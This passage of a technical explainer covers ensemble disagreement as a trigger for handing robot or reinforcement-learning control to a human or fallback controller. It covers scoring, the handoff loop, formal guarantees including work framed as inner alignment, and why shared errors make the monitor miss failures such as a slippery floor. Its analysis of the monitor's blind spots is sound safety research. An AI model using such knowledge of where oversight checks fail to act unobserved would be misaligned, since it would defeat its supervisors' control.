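# Ensemble disagreement as a trigger for handing off control in reinforcement learning and robotics

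## How an ensemble's disagreement can trigger a handoff

Ensemble disagreement measures how much the outputs of several models trained for the same task differ on one input. Engineers in robotics and reinforcement learning use it to decide when a robot should stop acting on those outputs. When the outputs differ too much, the robot passes control to a person or a simpler controller. Models trained slightly differently should agree where their training data constrained them and disagree where it did not, so high disagreement should indicate a situation the robot has not learned to handle, though how often it does has to be tested.

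The models together form an ensemble, and each model is a member. The trigger is the rule for giving up control based on a disagreement score, and it fires when the score exceeds a threshold. The handoff is the transfer of control and its later return. The supervisor who takes over is usually a person, though simulations often use a stronger policy instead. A fallback controller is a simple, trusted program that takes over instead of a supervisor, for example by braking.

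### What a robot learns, and why it drifts

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and learns to collect more reward over time. Three kinds of learned function matter here. A policy maps what the robot observes to an action. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so a planner can simulate a sequence of actions before the robot moves. A Q-function estimates the total future reward that follows an action in a state. For a self-driving car, the policy outputs a steering angle, the dynamics model predicts where the car will be a tenth of a second later, and the Q-function gives a single number estimating how well the drive will go if the car turns by that angle now.

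Many robot policies are learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, fits the policy to pairs of states and actions recorded from an expert. As Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, the expert's data cover the states the expert visited, but once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the human driver always kept to the middle of the lane. If the cloned policy makes a small error and drifts half a metre to the left, no demonstration shows how to steer back, so its next error is likely to be larger. Low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success on the road, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

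*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the physical system is stable, though it also gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid this. Dynamics models have a further weakness. A policy that trains inside a learned model ends up favouring actions that earn high reward only because the model is wrong about them. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call this model exploitation in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*.

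A person can watch for the drift and take over, an arrangement that *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, calls human-gated. Constant watching takes a lot of a person's time, so robot-gated methods, including disagreement triggers, automate the decision to ask for help.

### How members come to differ

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the general neural network method that most later work starts from. The method trains the same network several times (five by default), each time from different random starting weights and with the training examples in a different order, then combines the outputs. When the target is a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance is its estimate of the noise in the answer.

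Bootstrapping is another way to make members differ. Each member trains on its own sample of N examples, drawn at random with replacement from a data set of N. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this loss of data made their networks worse. Roboticists have often bootstrapped anyway. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) bootstrapped dynamics models and found five members sufficient in all their experiments. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) gave five policies for a simulated racing car different starting weights and different bootstrap samples. They trained each policy for 2,000 passes over its data without stopping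 early, so that the members would fit the demonstrations closely but still extrapolate differently elsewhere.

Ensemble members can extrapolate differently because training may leave some weights at their random starting values. In a toy case, each member has two weights, predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and trains on a single example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 in every member but leaves w₂ at its random starting value. All members then output 3 on the input (1, 0), but on (1, 2) they output 3 + 2w₂, which is different for each. If the starting weights have variance α², the predictions at (1, 2) have variance 4α².

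Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version for linear models with more weights than examples. The members' variance at an input equals α² times the squared length of the part of that input outside the span of the training data. Deep networks are not linear, so for them this is an intuition, but a plot in *EnsembleDAgger* is consistent with it. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum and plotted the members' variance over its two-dimensional state. The states with low variance clustered around those the expert had labelled.

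In Young's formula, the size of the disagreement depends on α, which engineers choose to make training work and which is unrelated to how much the robot has learned. A raw disagreement score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a threshold that suits one ensemble may not suit another.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task or the data, such as gusts of wind or demonstrators who pass an obstacle on the left half the time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives a way to tell them apart in an ensemble. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every member spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and epistemic if each member puts nearly all its probability on one answer but the answers differ.

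For numerical outputs the separation is a piece of algebra. Let member j output a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ², for M members in all. The variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = (1/M) Σⱼ σⱼ² + (1/M) Σⱼ (μⱼ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term averages the noise that the members predict, and is the aleatoric part. The second is the spread of their means, and is the disagreement. A trigger usually watches the second. A supervisor may well know what to do in a state the robot has never met, but has no better idea than the robot which way the next gust will blow.

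Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would reduce. Young objects that this depends on where the data come from. In his counterexample, every training input is 0 and its label is a coin flip, while a hidden bit determines the label at input 1. A million more samples at 0 would not reveal the hidden bit, but a single sample at 1 would. Similarly, more hours of driving on dry roads need not reduce the uncertainty about ice. The definition still holds if "more data" means data from the situations the model is uncertain about, which a robot has often been avoiding.

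### Scoring the disagreement

The commonest score is the variance across members. If members output actions a₁ to a_M with average ā, then

V = (1/M) Σⱼ (aⱼ − ā)²

Suppose five ensemble members each output a steering angle, with positive numbers to the right, and the variance threshold is 4 squared degrees (a standard deviation of 2 degrees). On a familiar stretch of road, the outputs are 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees. Their variance is 0.24, so the policy keeps control and the car steers at their average, 2.4 degrees to the right. At an unfamiliar junction, the outputs are −10, 12, 3, −6 and 9 degrees. Their variance is about 71, far above the threshold, so the policy hands off control.

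The average at the junction is 1.6 degrees, almost the same as before. A car that only averaged the five outputs would make a gentle right turn, although four of them differ from that angle by more than seven degrees.

The largest pairwise distance is a second score:

D = max over i, j of |aᵢ − aⱼ|

In this example, the score is 1 degree on the familiar road and 22 degrees at the junction. One stray member is enough to raise it, so it is the more cautious choice in a large ensemble. In small ensembles, the two scores may hardly differ. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found that with three dynamics models, both scores ranked test runs in almost the same order (a rank agreement of 0.993).

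When members output whole probability distributions, a score can compare those. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)], measures how badly the distribution q stands in for p, and is zero when the two are identical. Averaged over the members it gives

K = (1/M) Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ p̄)

where p̄ is the average of the members' distributions. If two members both put even odds on left and right, K is zero. If one is certain of left and the other of right, K is log 2, or about 0.69. Frauenknecht and colleagues list this score for dynamics models, alongside one that compares members in pairs. A divergence takes the predicted noise into account, which a plain distance does not. For two bell curves of equal width σ, the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ², so a gap of 4 degrees scores 8 when σ is 1 degree and only 0.125 when σ is 8.

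Actions usually have several components, so reducing disagreement to a single number takes some care. Petrazzini and Antonelo compute aᵀΣa, where a is the action under consideration (here steering and throttle) and Σ is the covariance matrix across members. They turn the result into a training reward, but it could also be used as a trigger. The score counts only disagreement along the direction of a. It also depends on the size of a, so an action close to zero gets a score close to zero however much the members disagree, and a trigger based on the score would miss that disagreement.

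For a Q-function ensemble the outputs are single numbers and the variance formula applies unchanged, but in units of reward instead of degrees.

### The handoff loop

At every control step, the robot passes its current observation through all members, computes the disagreement score and compares it with the threshold. Menda and colleagues call the learned policy the "novice" and the variance its "doubt". During training, their rule lets the novice act only if its doubt is below one limit and its average action is close enough to the expert's. A robot working alone can check only the first condition, because the second requires knowing the expert's action.

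If the score exceeds the threshold, the robot hands control to a supervisor, which may be a fallback controller or a person. A fallback controller can start braking at the next control step, whereas a person has to notice the request and work out what is going on, and the robot must stay safe in the meantime. The supervisor then corrects the problem, for example by steering a car back to the middle of the lane. In many training schemes, the robot records these corrections and learns from them later, since they come from the states its data lacked.

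The ensemble keeps scoring each new state while the supervisor is in control, and the policy can resume once the score has fallen. With a single threshold of 4 for both directions, a score fluctuating between 3.9 and 4.1 would switch control back and forth several times a second. A designer can avoid this by requiring a lower score, say 2, before control returns to the policy. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) explains that whenever a robot's current controller must give way, switching too late lets a failing action continue, while switching too early interrupts an action that would have succeeded. The choice of threshold also has to account for supervisors' limited time.

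*RESETTLE* (2026) runs this kind of loop on a pretrained robot policy. It draws two proposed actions from the policy under identical conditions and starts a corrective controller when the distance between them exceeds a quantile of the distances on five training trajectories. The proposals come from one policy with two random seeds, not from separately trained members, so the distance can also be large when the policy has learned two equally good ways to grasp a cup. *RESETTLE* treats disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty about the decision, not as a direct test of whether the task will fail.

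### False alarms and missed failures

Disagreement can fail as a proxy in two ways. In a false alarm, the members disagree although the policy would have managed, and the handoff wastes the supervisor's time. In a missed failure, the members agree and the policy fails anyway. Disagreement cannot reveal shared error, the part of the error that all members have in common. Suppose no member's training had covered fallen branches, and one on the familiar road made −15 degrees the right steering angle. Outputs of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 would still have a variance of 0.24.

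In a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, Khan and Šiljak found that ensemble disagreement fell when predictions got worse and rose when the physics stayed the same. Three dynamics models predicted each next step from the last three camera frames. For each change tested, 200 runs with the change were compared with otherwise identical runs without it. When the floor turned slippery midway and the block kept sliding instead of stopping, the error in its predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 of its normal level. A disagreement alarm that went off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

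They attribute this to the models making almost no use of how the block had moved from frame to frame, which is the information that reveals a slippery floor. The numbers will not carry over to other robots, because the ensemble had few members, each only lightly trained, and was tested on a single task. The mechanism is more general, since information that none of the members uses cannot make their predictions differ.

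The trigger also assumes that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. This is reasonable when the expert keeps a safe distance from danger, but Menda and colleagues, who state the assumption explicitly, note that it breaks down when the expert must regularly pass close to danger to complete the task. On a narrow mountain road, for example, every state may be familiar even though the car is always close to a drop.

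### Kinds of evidence

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) sort safety claims by whether they rest on a formal guarantee, statistical support, or behaviour observed in experiments. They describe intervention triggered by uncertainty as an immature part of the field. Research on disagreement triggers includes all three kinds of backing, and different studies test different parts of the loop.

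Proofs can cover every case that meets their assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but they don't show whether a particular neural network meets those assumptions. In simulated training, researchers can crash a robot thousands of times and count the crashes exactly, though the supervisor is usually a program that, unlike a person, responds at once and never tires. Benchmarks allow fair comparison by running many methods on the same tasks or data sets, but most measure the reward a method earns, which can be high despite a badly timed stop. Timing measurements show whether five or ten networks can produce a score before the next control step is due, but not whether the score is any good.

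Researchers can apply many triggers to the same recorded failures and see which would have fired, and how early. The recordings can't show whether a rescue would have worked, because the robot never handed off control. Only trials with physical robots and people test the whole handoff, including people's slow reactions and distraction, and real contact forces. These trials are expensive, so they tend to have few runs and supervisors, and a rare failure may never occur in them.

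## Proofs that asking when models disagree is safe

The earliest proofs about disagreement dealt with saving a teacher's time rather than with safety. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, trained a committee of models on the same examples and asked the teacher only about inputs that split the committee evenly between yes and no. In their simplest case, the models must locate a hidden number between 0 and 1 by learning whether given points lie above or below it. The average error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples when the points are random, but exponentially when they are chosen by disagreement, because each answer then rules out a sizeable share of the remaining possibilities. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that two members are enough for this exponential decrease if the information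 gained per question stays above some positive amount.

Nothing limits how many mistakes a committee of this kind can make while it learns, so a robot that can crash needs a stricter rule.

### Acting only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a learning task in which a single wrong answer counts as failure. The learner starts with a known set of hypotheses, one of which is the true rule. Inputs arrive one at a time, possibly in the least helpful order. For each input, the learner must give either an answer or "I don't know", and it sees the true answer only after "I don't know". The goal is to limit the number of "I don't know" responses.

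For a finite set of deterministic hypotheses, their enumeration algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer so far. At the start, this is the whole set.
2. When an input arrives, compute the output of every hypothesis on the list.
3. If the outputs are all the same, give that output.
4. If any two differ, output "I don't know", get the true answer from the supervisor, and delete every hypothesis that had it wrong.

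The algorithm never deletes the true rule, which is on the list from the start and never gives a wrong answer. When all the outputs agree, they match the true rule's output, so the answer is correct. When two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis. Because the true rule always stays on the list, an algorithm that starts with H hypotheses can say "I don't know" at most H − 1 times.

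Suppose a warehouse cart must stop whenever an obstacle is within k metres, where k is an unknown whole number from 1 to 8. There are eight hypotheses, so the cart will need help at most seven times. If k is 6 and an obstacle is at 4.5 metres, hypotheses 5 to 8 give "stop" and 1 to 4 give "carry on". The supervisor stops the cart, which leaves 5 to 8. An obstacle at 6.5 metres then leaves 5 and 6, and one at 5.5 metres leaves only 6, after three requests. But the cart cannot choose where obstacles appear. If k is 1 and the cart rolls towards a wall, checking at 7.5 metres, 6.5 metres and so on down to 1.5, each request removes only one hypothesis and the cart needs all seven requests.

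A learner that never guesses may have to ask for the answer many times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of a rule that is "yes" for exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible settings of n switches. A learner that must be certain may need 2ⁿ − 1 requests, which is over a million for 20 switches, while one that always guesses "no" makes only one mistake. Allowing a few mistakes can reduce the number of requests, and *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) extends this approach to infinite sets of hypotheses.

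Some infinite sets of hypotheses can be learned with a limited number of requests, even when no mistakes are allowed. For a linear rule with d weights and no noise, Li and colleagues' algorithm needs at most d requests, because the answer to any input in the span of earlier inputs follows from the earlier answers. Noise makes learning harder because a single surprising answer is no longer a reason to delete a hypothesis. Estimating one unknown probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 185 requests by their formula, (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure.

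### Imitating a supervisor who varies

Human supervisors vary in how they act, and a crashed robot does not start again from the beginning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved guarantees for an imitator under both conditions. The imitator has a finite or countable set of models of the supervisor, each of which assigns a probability to every action given everything that has happened so far. Each model starts with a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. Whenever the supervisor acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weights do not change when the imitator acts alone.

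The imitator does not delete models outright. It ranks them from heaviest to lightest and takes seriously every model n for which

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α is a small number that the designer picks. A smaller α lets in more models and makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in this set gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the leftover,

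θ = 1 − Σₐ minₘ pₘ(a),

is the probability that it hands the decision to the supervisor.

Take two models of a driver at a junction, each with a starting weight of 0.5, and set α to 0.01.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Straight | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column sums to 0.5, so the imitator asks for help half the time. If both models had given the same odds, however uncertain, it would not have asked. The imitator therefore asks because the models disagree, not because the driver's choices are random.

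Suppose the imitator asks, and the driver goes straight. The weights become 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. If the driver goes straight at the first five requests, B's weight falls to 0.007, below α, so B leaves the set. Only A remains, so θ is zero and the imitator never asks again.

This would be a mistake if B were the true model, but a driver who follows B goes straight five times in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Other sequences of answers could also remove B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the true model ever leaving the set is at most α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. Here the bound is 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

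As long as the true model is in the set, the lowest probability that any model assigns to an action cannot exceed its true probability, so the imitator never takes, on its own, an action that the supervisor would never take. Any other action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the supervisor were always in control, counting the times the supervisor takes over. For example, if A is the true model, the car turns left with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is 1.5 times the driver's 0.1.

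These factors multiply from step to step, so a long run is only safe if θ shrinks. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ (number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, requests must become rare, although they may never stop. This leads to an upper limit on the probability that a bad event, such as a crash, happens while the true model is in the set. The limit approaches zero as the event becomes less likely under the supervisor.

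Both limits are numerically very loose. For the junction, the right-hand side of the formula is 180 million. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on the probability of a bad event is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless the supervisor's own chance of causing that event is below about 1 in 10²⁴⁵⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

Their simulated example went far better than the formula would suggest. An imitator with 531,441 possible models, including the true one by construction, chose restaurants for a travel agent's three clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About five-eighths of the steps required no restaurant choice, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of the steps that did.

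Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same set of models to predict harm directly. Their guardrail blocks an action if any model in the set predicts a probability of harm above a limit. They tested it on 10,000 rounds of a game in which too high a reward sets off an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and with α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did no better overall than averaging the models' predictions.

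### What the proofs assume

All of these guarantees need the true rule to be among the models. Suppose the cart's real stopping distance is 3.5 metres, which is not one of its eight hypotheses. It meets an obstacle at 3.7 metres, the supervisor lets it carry on, and the algorithm deletes hypotheses 4 to 8. At 3.2 metres the cart should stop, but hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 all give "carry on", so it keeps going without asking. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but have not proved it.

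*Online Learning with Abstention (2017)* drops the assumption and gives a weaker guarantee on regret, the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best rule available to it. This guarantee allows some wrong answers, which is acceptable for sorting email but not for a robot that a single mistake could destroy.

The obvious remedy is to include more models, but each one then starts with less weight, so α has to be lower and the imitator makes more requests. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which each of N models is wrong at a different decision and right at all the others. A request may then remove only one model, so the imitator needs about N requests. Cohen agreed with the arithmetic but found the case far-fetched, expecting a typical early observation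 to rule out at least half of the wrong models that started with more weight than the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed no longer requiring unanimity. Suppose the dangerous models have a total weight of at most ε and the true one has at least δ. With two possible actions, the imitator can safely take the one whose supporters outweigh the other's by more than ε, and ask only when the margin is smaller. The number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001, that is about 100 requests, whereas requiring unanimity could take up to 10,000. Christiano accepted the argument for supervisors who always act the same way, but thought ε/δ might be enormous in practice.

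Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use starting weights in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They first prove that no method can succeed in general. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections, where the right action in each is unrelated to the right action in the others. A robot that rarely asks for help will never have asked about most sections, so it has to guess there. Over a long enough run, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

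They get around this by assuming that an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the supervisor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Their robot asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which it has seen the supervisor take the action it is considering. The trigger is therefore distance from past data, not disagreement. Under these assumptions, as the run gets longer, the robot's extra risk of catastrophe over the supervisor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. But that share falls slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe, and a camera image takes thousands. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit is about 100,000 requests with one number and 720,000 with ten. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible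 Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to robots that must also earn reward in a world where some actions cannot be undone.

These proofs don't guarantee that a robot will be safer than its supervisor. If the supervisor will eventually crash, a robot that does no worse may crash too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest avoiding high-stakes applications for which no reliably safe supervisor exists. Cohen and colleagues' limit on bad events also requires the supervisor to act the same way whether or not the imitator was just in control. But a person who looks up from a phone to find the car already in trouble will not drive as well as one who has been driving all along.

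### What is left for five similar networks

An ensemble of five similar networks violates the assumption that the truth is among the models, because none of the five will match a human driver exactly. It is also far from a rich set of models. If one of the five were exactly right, the robot could delete the networks that were wrong after each request, and it would need at most four requests in total. In practice, engineers usually retrain all the members on the supervisor's corrections, and the members normally have equal votes regardless of how well each has predicted. The guarantee for MOReL, a method that plans with learned dynamics models, similarly depends on a reliable detector of unfamiliar states, which an ensemble can only approximate.

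One step in Li and colleagues' work does apply to a disagreement threshold. Suppose two learners' steering angles differ by at most 4 degrees, and one of them is within 1 degree of the right angle. Their average is at most 2 degrees from the accurate learner's angle, so it is at most 3 degrees from the right angle. Similarly, if the largest distance between any two of five members is D, and the best member is off by e, the average of all five is off by at most 0.8D + e.

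This is a much weaker assumption than the full proofs make, since a different member can be accurate in each situation, but at least one always has to be. None was in the earlier example of the fallen branch, where D was only 1 degree but even the best member was off by 17.

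## Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

A little algebra shows why disagreement missed the error in the fallen-branch example, and which part of an ensemble's error it does measure.

### Shared and individual error

Let y be the right output for some input, such as the correct steering angle. Member j's prediction is

fⱼ = y + c + eⱼ

where c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and eⱼ is member j's individual error. Suppose that both kinds of error average zero over the situations the robot meets, with variances σ_c² and σ_e², and that the individual errors are independent of each other and of c. The average prediction is then y + c + ē, where ē is the average of the individual errors. Subtracting it from one member's prediction gives

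fⱼ − f̄ = eⱼ − ē

Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels both the truth and the error they share, so any score built from differences between members depends only on their individual errors. If those errors have variance σ_e², the expected variance across M members is σ_e²(M − 1)/M, and multiplying by M/(M − 1) recovers σ_e². *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the same correction to compare ensembles of different sizes.

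The shared error does not cancel when the average is compared with the truth:

E[(f̄ − y)²] = σ_c² + σ_e²/M

If an ensemble has five members, with a shared error variance of 0.9 and an individual variance of 0.1, the corrected disagreement is 0.1 on average, while the squared error of the mean is 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92. An engineer who assumed that all the error was individual would expect 0.1/5 = 0.02, which is 46 times too small. Adding members barely helps, since ten would bring the squared error down to 0.91 and a hundred to 0.901, and no number could bring it below 0.9.

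A trigger can still work when the shared error is large, provided that this error rises and falls with the individual error. If the shared error were nine times the individual variance in every situation, disagreement would rank situations correctly and the engineer would only need a lower threshold. The ranking can fail when the ratio changes between situations, as it did on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where the prediction error nearly tripled while disagreement fell.

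### Separate programmers, common faults

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before anyone built ensembles of deep networks. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their outputs. Some of these systems used disagreement as a trigger. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control ran two programs on separate microprocessors and disconnected after a set delay if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results. Both designs relied on the two programs not making the same mistake at the same time.

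*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

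Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those.

The faults behind these failures were often reasonable mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson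 suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability the most critical systems need.

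### What the members have in common

The 27 students had varied educations and chose their own algorithms, whereas the members of a typical neural network ensemble share the same design, training data and training procedure.

The data are the most obvious source of shared error. Every member inherits the gaps and systematic mistakes in the demonstrations. If a badly calibrated sensor recorded every steering angle 3 degrees too far to the left, all the members would learn the offset, and more recordings from that sensor would make them agree on it more closely. Q-functions in an ensemble can also become dependent on one another when they train towards the same estimates of future reward.

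Ensemble members that share a network design also share any error caused by what that design cannot represent. Some designs also push members towards similar answers. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that work on graphs, such as road maps, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. In one test, ensembles of five networks estimated traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. Their estimates were more accurate than a constant guess, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4. But they did worse on a score that also penalises misplaced confidence, getting 2.39 against 1.37 for a constant guess with a constant margin of error (lower is better). The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at points where it had training data.

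Across eight data sets, Vieira and colleagues found that independently trained graph networks tended to make similar predictions. Compared with a single network, an ensemble typically raised the likelihood of the right answer by about 5% when the output was a number and by less than 1% when it was a category. Earlier work on images had reported gains of about 20%. Ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five. Vieira and colleagues attribute the similar predictions to the way graph networks smooth information between neighbours, so the result may not apply to a policy without that structure.

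The training procedure is a subtler cause. A large network can fit its training data in endlessly many ways, and the procedure tends to favour the same kind of fit each time. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analysed this for models that compute many random features of the input and train only the weights that combine them. With more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest. Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models is identical to one infinitely wide model, f∞. The variance across members at an input x is therefore

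Var[f(x)] = E[(f(x) − f∞(x))²]

This formula does not include the true answer, y. Disagreement measures only how far the members scatter around the infinitely wide model, not the error they share, f∞(x) − y, which is the distance from that model to the truth. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the scatter behaves like a standard measure of uncertainty and depends on how well the training data cover x. With more realistic features, Dern and colleagues found that the scatter could differ substantially from that measure. They also trained ordinary neural networks on 12,000 house prices and saw a similar but weaker match between ensembles and single large networks. This result is more relevant to control than most of the work on images because the networks output numbers, and a robot's actions are usually numbers too.

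Members have the most in common when they all start from one trained model. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, then tested them on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. They measured disagreement as the average divergence between five networks' output probabilities. Disagreement was 0.384 for networks trained from different random starts, 0.153 for snapshots taken along a single training run, and 0.034 for networks made by adding a simple kind of random noise to one run's final weights.

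Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models that shared part of their training and then trained separately. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a simple mathematical curve. They warn that this limits ensembles made by adding small sets of trainable weights to one pretrained model, a method known as LoRA. Training the added weights in different ways can restore some of the lost disagreement. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five output modules with varied settings, all attached to one pretrained language model, gave a better uncertainty signal than fifteen with identical settings. The same concern applies to robot policies fine-tuned from one base model.

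### How much disagreement adds

Different random starts clearly produce more variety than a single training run, but they do not make errors independent. Fort and colleagues worked out how often two classifiers would disagree if they did. For two networks that are each right on 90% of images in ten classes, it would be

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9 ≈ 0.189

or about 19% of images. The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the last covers images where both are wrong in different ways. Independently trained networks disagreed less often than this ideal.

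Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement adds information beyond a single network's own probabilities. They tested thirteen ensembles of five image classifiers on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones, which came from other sources or had added distortions. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images, as expected, but so was each network's own uncertainty. Among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most, or too small to distinguish from chance.

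They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that performed about equally well. Both improved over a single small network on largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on new ones. Disagreement on an image therefore seems to predict how much a larger network would help there, which fits what Dern and colleagues later proved for their simpler models.

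Even so, disagreement may not be redundant in a robot. A single classifier provides an uncertainty score because it outputs a probability for every class, but a steering policy that outputs only an angle provides no such score, and an ensemble may be the simplest way to get one. Image tests also leave out the effect of an error on later inputs. A steering error moves the car and so changes what the policy sees next, whereas misclassifying one photograph has no effect on the next. If the ensemble members share a small error, they might not disagree until it has carried the car to the edge of the lane, where no demonstration constrains them. The trigger would then fire, though perhaps too late, and tests on separate images cannot measure the delay.

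Larger models disagree less, but measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that their disagreement will remain useful. The researchers divided the avoidable error of language models into a "visible" part, which averaging the members removes, and an "invisible" part, which remains. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the error even as it shrinks. The exact share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself, which nobody knows precisely. Because disagreement shrinks with size, a trigger threshold chosen for a small model would be too high for a larger one.

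### Making the members differ

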